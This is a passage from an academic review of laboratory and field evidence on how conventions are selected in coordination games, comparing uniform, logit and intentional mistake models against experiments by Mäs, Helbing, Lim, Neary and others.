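Uniform mistakes do not fit behaviour in any of the three games. For the circle, Mäs and Helbing fitted logit choice and found a noise level η of about two thirds of a unit. At that level, people would choose the worse colour 18 per cent of the time when its payoff is 1 unit lower, 1.1 per cent when it is 3 units lower, and 0.06 per cent when it is 5 units lower. Mäs and Nax also found patterns that logit choice does not capture. Some people made more mistakes than others, and mistakes varied with recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error.

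People also made costlier mistakes less often in the contract game, though the effect was weaker. Depending on the group, a mistake that cost 100 Hong Kong dollars more was about 27 to 45 per cent less likely.

Lim and Neary, by contrast, found in their data as a whole that people made fewer mistakes when the best reply had a higher payoff, but that the other action's payoff made no clear difference. Logit choice requires both payoffs to matter, and none of the 12 groups showed both effects with the sign it predicts.

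However, these two payoffs hardly vary independently in their game. In one version, when someone prefers a and a is their best reply, each additional person who chooses a raises the payoff to a by 3 points and lowers the payoff to b by about 2.3. A larger loss therefore always comes with a higher payoff from the best reply, and the analysis can separate the two only by comparing people with different preferences or different best replies. The contract game doesn't help separate them, because once everyone names the same contract, any other contract pays nothing and the loss from a mistake equals the payoff from the best reply.

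The distinction can change which equilibrium is selected. Suppose, in the spirit of Bergin and Lipman's example, that the cost of a mistake in the stag hunt is the payoff the hunter would get from the best reply, not the payoff difference. If a shared stag is worth s and a hare 2, the border between the basins is at a Stag share of 2/s, and the costs of leaving the two equilibria, per member of the population, are

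- all Hare: 2 × 2/s = 4/s,
- all Stag: the integral of sx from 2/s to 1, which is s/2 − 2/s.

All Stag is harder to leave once s exceeds √12, or about 3.46, whereas under uniform mistakes and logit choice s must exceed 4. So for a stag worth 3.7, we cannot use an experiment to predict the convention unless it distinguishes between the two kinds of cost.

### Mistakes with a purpose

Lim and Neary found that mistakes came mostly from people who disliked the current best reply. In the first of their three games, when a was the best reply, people who preferred a departed from it 2 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people who preferred b. Logit choice predicts a difference in the same direction, so what looks like protest may reflect the smaller loss from departing. When everyone chooses a, a person who prefers b loses 33 points by leaving, while a person who prefers a loses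 57.

A game with five contracts separates the two explanations better, because a person who makes a mistake can ask for more or for less. Of 1,012 mistakes in the contract game, 844 were consistent with trying to get a better deal. When the middle contract was the best reply, half of the alternatives would have paid more, yet people in one role chose these in 94 per cent of their mistakes. People in the other role rarely departed from the middle contract, and only 41 per cent of their mistakes were requests for more. The bias was therefore strong among people who made many mistakes and much weaker, or absent, among those who made few.

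Mistakes also came in runs. In Lim and Neary's games, people made a mistake about half the time if they had made one in the previous round, but only 3 to 4 per cent of the time if they had chosen a best reply. In exit surveys, some participants said they had wanted to signal their unhappiness to the others. But a few stubborn people in each group would produce the same pattern without any signalling, because they would make most of the mistakes. Mäs and Nax found differences between individuals on the circle but little clustering of mistakes in time.

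Either explanation conflicts with the assumption that mistakes are independent. If they were independent, at an average rate of 7.6 per cent, a given person would err in two particular consecutive rounds about one time in 170. With runs of mistakes like those in the experiment, the chance is about one in 26. A convention that changes only when people dissent persistently is therefore easier to overturn than a model with independent mistakes implies.

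Some mistakes have no purpose. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* attributes roughly half of the noise in its participants' strategic behaviour to small errors in judging what the options are worth. An observed mistake rate therefore probably combines misjudgement, experimentation and protest, which may not become rarer at the same speed when people take more care.

Suppose people in a bargaining game follow logit choice, so they deviate less often when they would lose more by it, and they only ever deviate by asking for more. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* proves that the selected contract is then the egalitarian one, which gives both sides the same payoff. When contracts differ by small steps, about half of either side must ask for slightly more before the other side gives in. The side that currently gets less loses less by asking, so it is more likely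 to bring about a change. The contract hardest to leave is therefore the one under which the worse-off side gets the most.

Three of the five groups settled on the contract that corresponds to the Nash solution, one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky contract and one on the egalitarian contract. This does not refute the prediction, which concerns the long run and not the first convention a group reaches. In three pilot sessions where people could see both sides' payoffs, every group settled on the egalitarian contract within a few rounds. Those participants may have brought a norm of equal division with them.

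### Groups that changed convention unaided

On the circle, nobody planted dissenters or changed the payoffs during play, so any change of convention had to come from the participants' choices. Most people started with their preferred colour, the one that earned them the bonus. If everyone does so, each person has two neighbours of each colour. With a bonus of 1, the preferred colour then earns 3 and the other earns 2, so nobody gains by switching. Error-free best reply therefore predicts that the colours stay mixed.

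With the small bonus, a mistake lowers a player's payoff by only 1 unit. At the estimated noise level, a group of 20 makes three or four such mistakes per round, and two well-placed ones are enough to set off a cascade around the circle. With a bonus of 3, a mistake lowers the payoff by 3 units, and a few mistakes die out because a person needs four neighbours of the other colour before switching raises their payoff. Mäs and Helbing therefore expected a single colour to take over only with the small bonus. All three groups with the small bonus quickly agreed on one colour and kept it, while all three with the large bonus stayed mixed for 150 rounds.

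This is good evidence that rare individual mistakes can determine what a group does. It is weaker evidence for logit choice in particular, because Mäs and Helbing estimated the noise level partly from the same groups. However, their simulations gave similar predictions at other noise levels.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed who was linked to whom, so that each person's four neighbours all preferred the opposite colour. If everyone starts with their preferred colour and then plays a best reply to the previous round, everyone switches colour every round. With the small bonus, the model predicted that this would continue throughout the experiment, with or without random mistakes. Real groups soon stopped switching and agreed on a colour, because people noticed their neighbours' switching and no longer expected them to repeat their last choice. The model's learning rule was wrong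 in this experiment, and adding random mistakes did not correct its prediction.

Lim and Neary's groups changed convention often, moving from one basin of attraction to another between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds. An equilibrium in which each side used its own favourite action lay between the two uniform conventions. In the first game, about three people could move the group out of this equilibrium in either direction. In all but one especially volatile group, every move between the uniform conventions passed through this middle state. Ellison's modified coradius relies on this kind of step-by-step change.

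The conventions that play eventually reached can be compared with the stochastically stable ones:

| Number who prefer a and b | Uniform mistakes | Logit choice | Intentional mistakes | Play eventually reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | All b | All b | All b | All b |
| 12 and 8 | All a | All a | All b | All a |
| 15 and 5 | All a | All b | All b | All a |

Assuming uniform mistakes predicts the outcome of all three games correctly, although the individual choices clearly were not uniform. With only three games and four groups for each, this may be luck. In the last game, 15 of the 20 people wanted a from the start, so a theory of mistakes is hardly needed to explain the outcome.

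### Repeated stag hunts

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck designed three stag hunts in 2001 that differ only in how much a player gains by choosing the better reply. In each game, the efficient action pays 45 if the partner also chooses it and 0 otherwise. It is the better reply only if more than 80 per cent of the others choose it, so the safe action is risk dominant.

| Safe action pays, against efficient / safe | Loss from deviating alone at the efficient convention | Loss from deviating alone at the safe convention |
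|---|---|---|
| 35 / 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 / 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 42 / 12 | 3 | 12 |

A theory that counts mistakes makes the same prediction for all three games, because in groups of eight it always takes two mistakes to leave the efficient convention and six to leave the safe one. But when the losses from a mistake were larger, people followed best replies more closely and ended up at the safe convention more often. This supports models in which mistakes depend on payoffs, but it also shows that a group's path from its first few rounds can decide the outcome before rare mistakes have had time to matter.

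Earlier experiments had suggested that risk dominance was a good predictor. Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments in 1990 on the minimum-effort game, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Large groups consistently fell to low effort. Lim and Neary object that all the standard models predict this result, so it cannot show which of them is right.

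In other stag hunt experiments, players settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar but not identical stag hunts. When a convention emerged, it was the payoff-dominant one, as in an earlier experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. People who face a new version each time cannot just repeat what worked in the last game, and may learn a general principle instead. Adaptive play does not allow for lessons carried over from other games. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* likewise reports that experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium although it was not risk dominant. The players' reactions when somebody departed from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance.

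### Planted dissenters and changing payoffs

In some experiments, researchers introduce the dissent themselves. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues had online groups agree on a name for a pictured face, with pairs earning money when their names matched. They then added planted participants who always used the same new name. Once these participants made up about a quarter of the group, the others adopted the new name. Smaller minorities failed to change the group's choice.

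If people responded to what the whole group did, planting a quarter of the group would not be enough to make the others switch, because neither name is better in itself and a new one is worth using only when at least half the group uses it. Small samples can explain the difference. Suppose that people remember their last 12 partners and switch when at least half of them used the new name. When a quarter of all partners are planted, about 5 per cent of people will have met enough of them to switch, compared with only about 0.5 per cent when 15 per cent are planted. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

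The experiment's result fits the models in which people judge by a few observations. But because the dissenters were planted, it tests how people respond to dissent, not whether a quarter of a group would ever dissent spontaneously. The planted participants also kept using the new name however often it failed to match, which hardly anyone does when paid for matching.

In a 2021 experiment, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler gradually changed the payoffs, without planting any participants, so that more and more people came to prefer a new norm. Anyone who left the old norm still faced a penalty for failing to match others, so the share of dissenters needed for change depended on the penalty and was not a fixed figure such as a quarter. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept a norm that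 had become harmful. The pressure to change again came from outside the group, whereas stochastic stability concerns whether a population would change convention while its payoffs stay the same.

### Farm contracts and political change

Field evidence covers longer periods, but nobody can observe the mistakes. Peyton Young and Mary Burke studied crop-sharing contracts in Illinois, under which a tenant farms the land and pays the owner a share of the harvest. In a 1990s survey, almost all contracts gave the tenant half, three fifths or two thirds of the harvest. The tenant's customary share was half in the north and two thirds in the south. Soil quality varies greatly from farm to farm within each region, but the shares hardly varied with it.

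We would expect this pattern if neighbours follow each other's terms and distant regions settle on different conventions. It is harder to explain if each owner and tenant agree on terms that suit their land. But northern soil is better on average, so owners there may get a larger share for ordinary economic reasons, and rounding the shares may hide smaller differences. The regions also had different early settlers, who may have brought different customs. In that case the pattern shows that conventions last, but not that random mistakes selected them. A single survey also cannot show how often a district changed its custom, or who started the change.

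Suresh Naidu, Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles cite history in support of their model, in which mistakes are intentional. In South Africa, for example, Black workers and students led strikes and protests against apartheid for decades before it ended in the early 1990s. The challenge came from the people who were worse off under apartheid, as the model predicts.

Yet unions and political parties organised much of this resistance, so people did not depart from the convention independently. Sanctions and the end of the Cold War also changed what each side could gain from keeping the old order. Either organised action or changed payoffs is enough to explain a transition without rare, independent mistakes. Well-known cases are also a biased sample, since people remember successful revolts better than failed ones. A proper test would need a record of both successes and failures, and some measure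 of the payoffs at the time.

### What a few hundred rounds can test

No laboratory can observe the limit as the mistake rate approaches zero. Suppose that 20 people play the original stag hunt, all respond to the previous round, and each errs independently with probability 0.04. The group leaves all Stag only if at least seven people err in the same round, which happens about once in 125,000 rounds, or once in more than 600 experiments of 200 rounds each. If the mistake rate falls to 1 per cent, the average wait rises to about 1.4 billion rounds. To estimate the share of time spent in each equilibrium, an experimenter would need to see the group switch back and forth many times.

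What experiments can test are predictions at the noise levels people actually have. *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* does this with minimum-effort games. Each player receives the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort. For any c between 0 and 1, every common level of effort is an equilibrium, so neither the list of equilibria nor a simple best-reply model predicts that c will matter. With two players, the game has the potential

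V = min(e₁, e₂) − c(e₁ + e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two efforts. If both efforts rise by 1, V changes by 1 − 2c, so logit choice favours high effort when c is below one half and low effort when it is above. With positive noise, effort should fall gradually as c rises. In the experiment, higher costs did reduce effort, and a model with a single noise parameter fitted average behaviour in the final rounds.

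Experiments can also vary the stakes, as Battalio and colleagues did, and measure how quickly mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. But the limit as noise vanishes depends on mistakes too rare to appear in the data. The 13 groups on the circle made 39,000 choices in total. If people followed logit choice but also pressed the wrong button once in 100,000 choices, regardless of the cost, the experiment would probably have recorded no such slip. Yet at the estimated noise level, these slips would be about 30 times as common as logit mistakes that cost 10 units. Where a change of convention requires mistakes that costly, the slips would determine how it happens.
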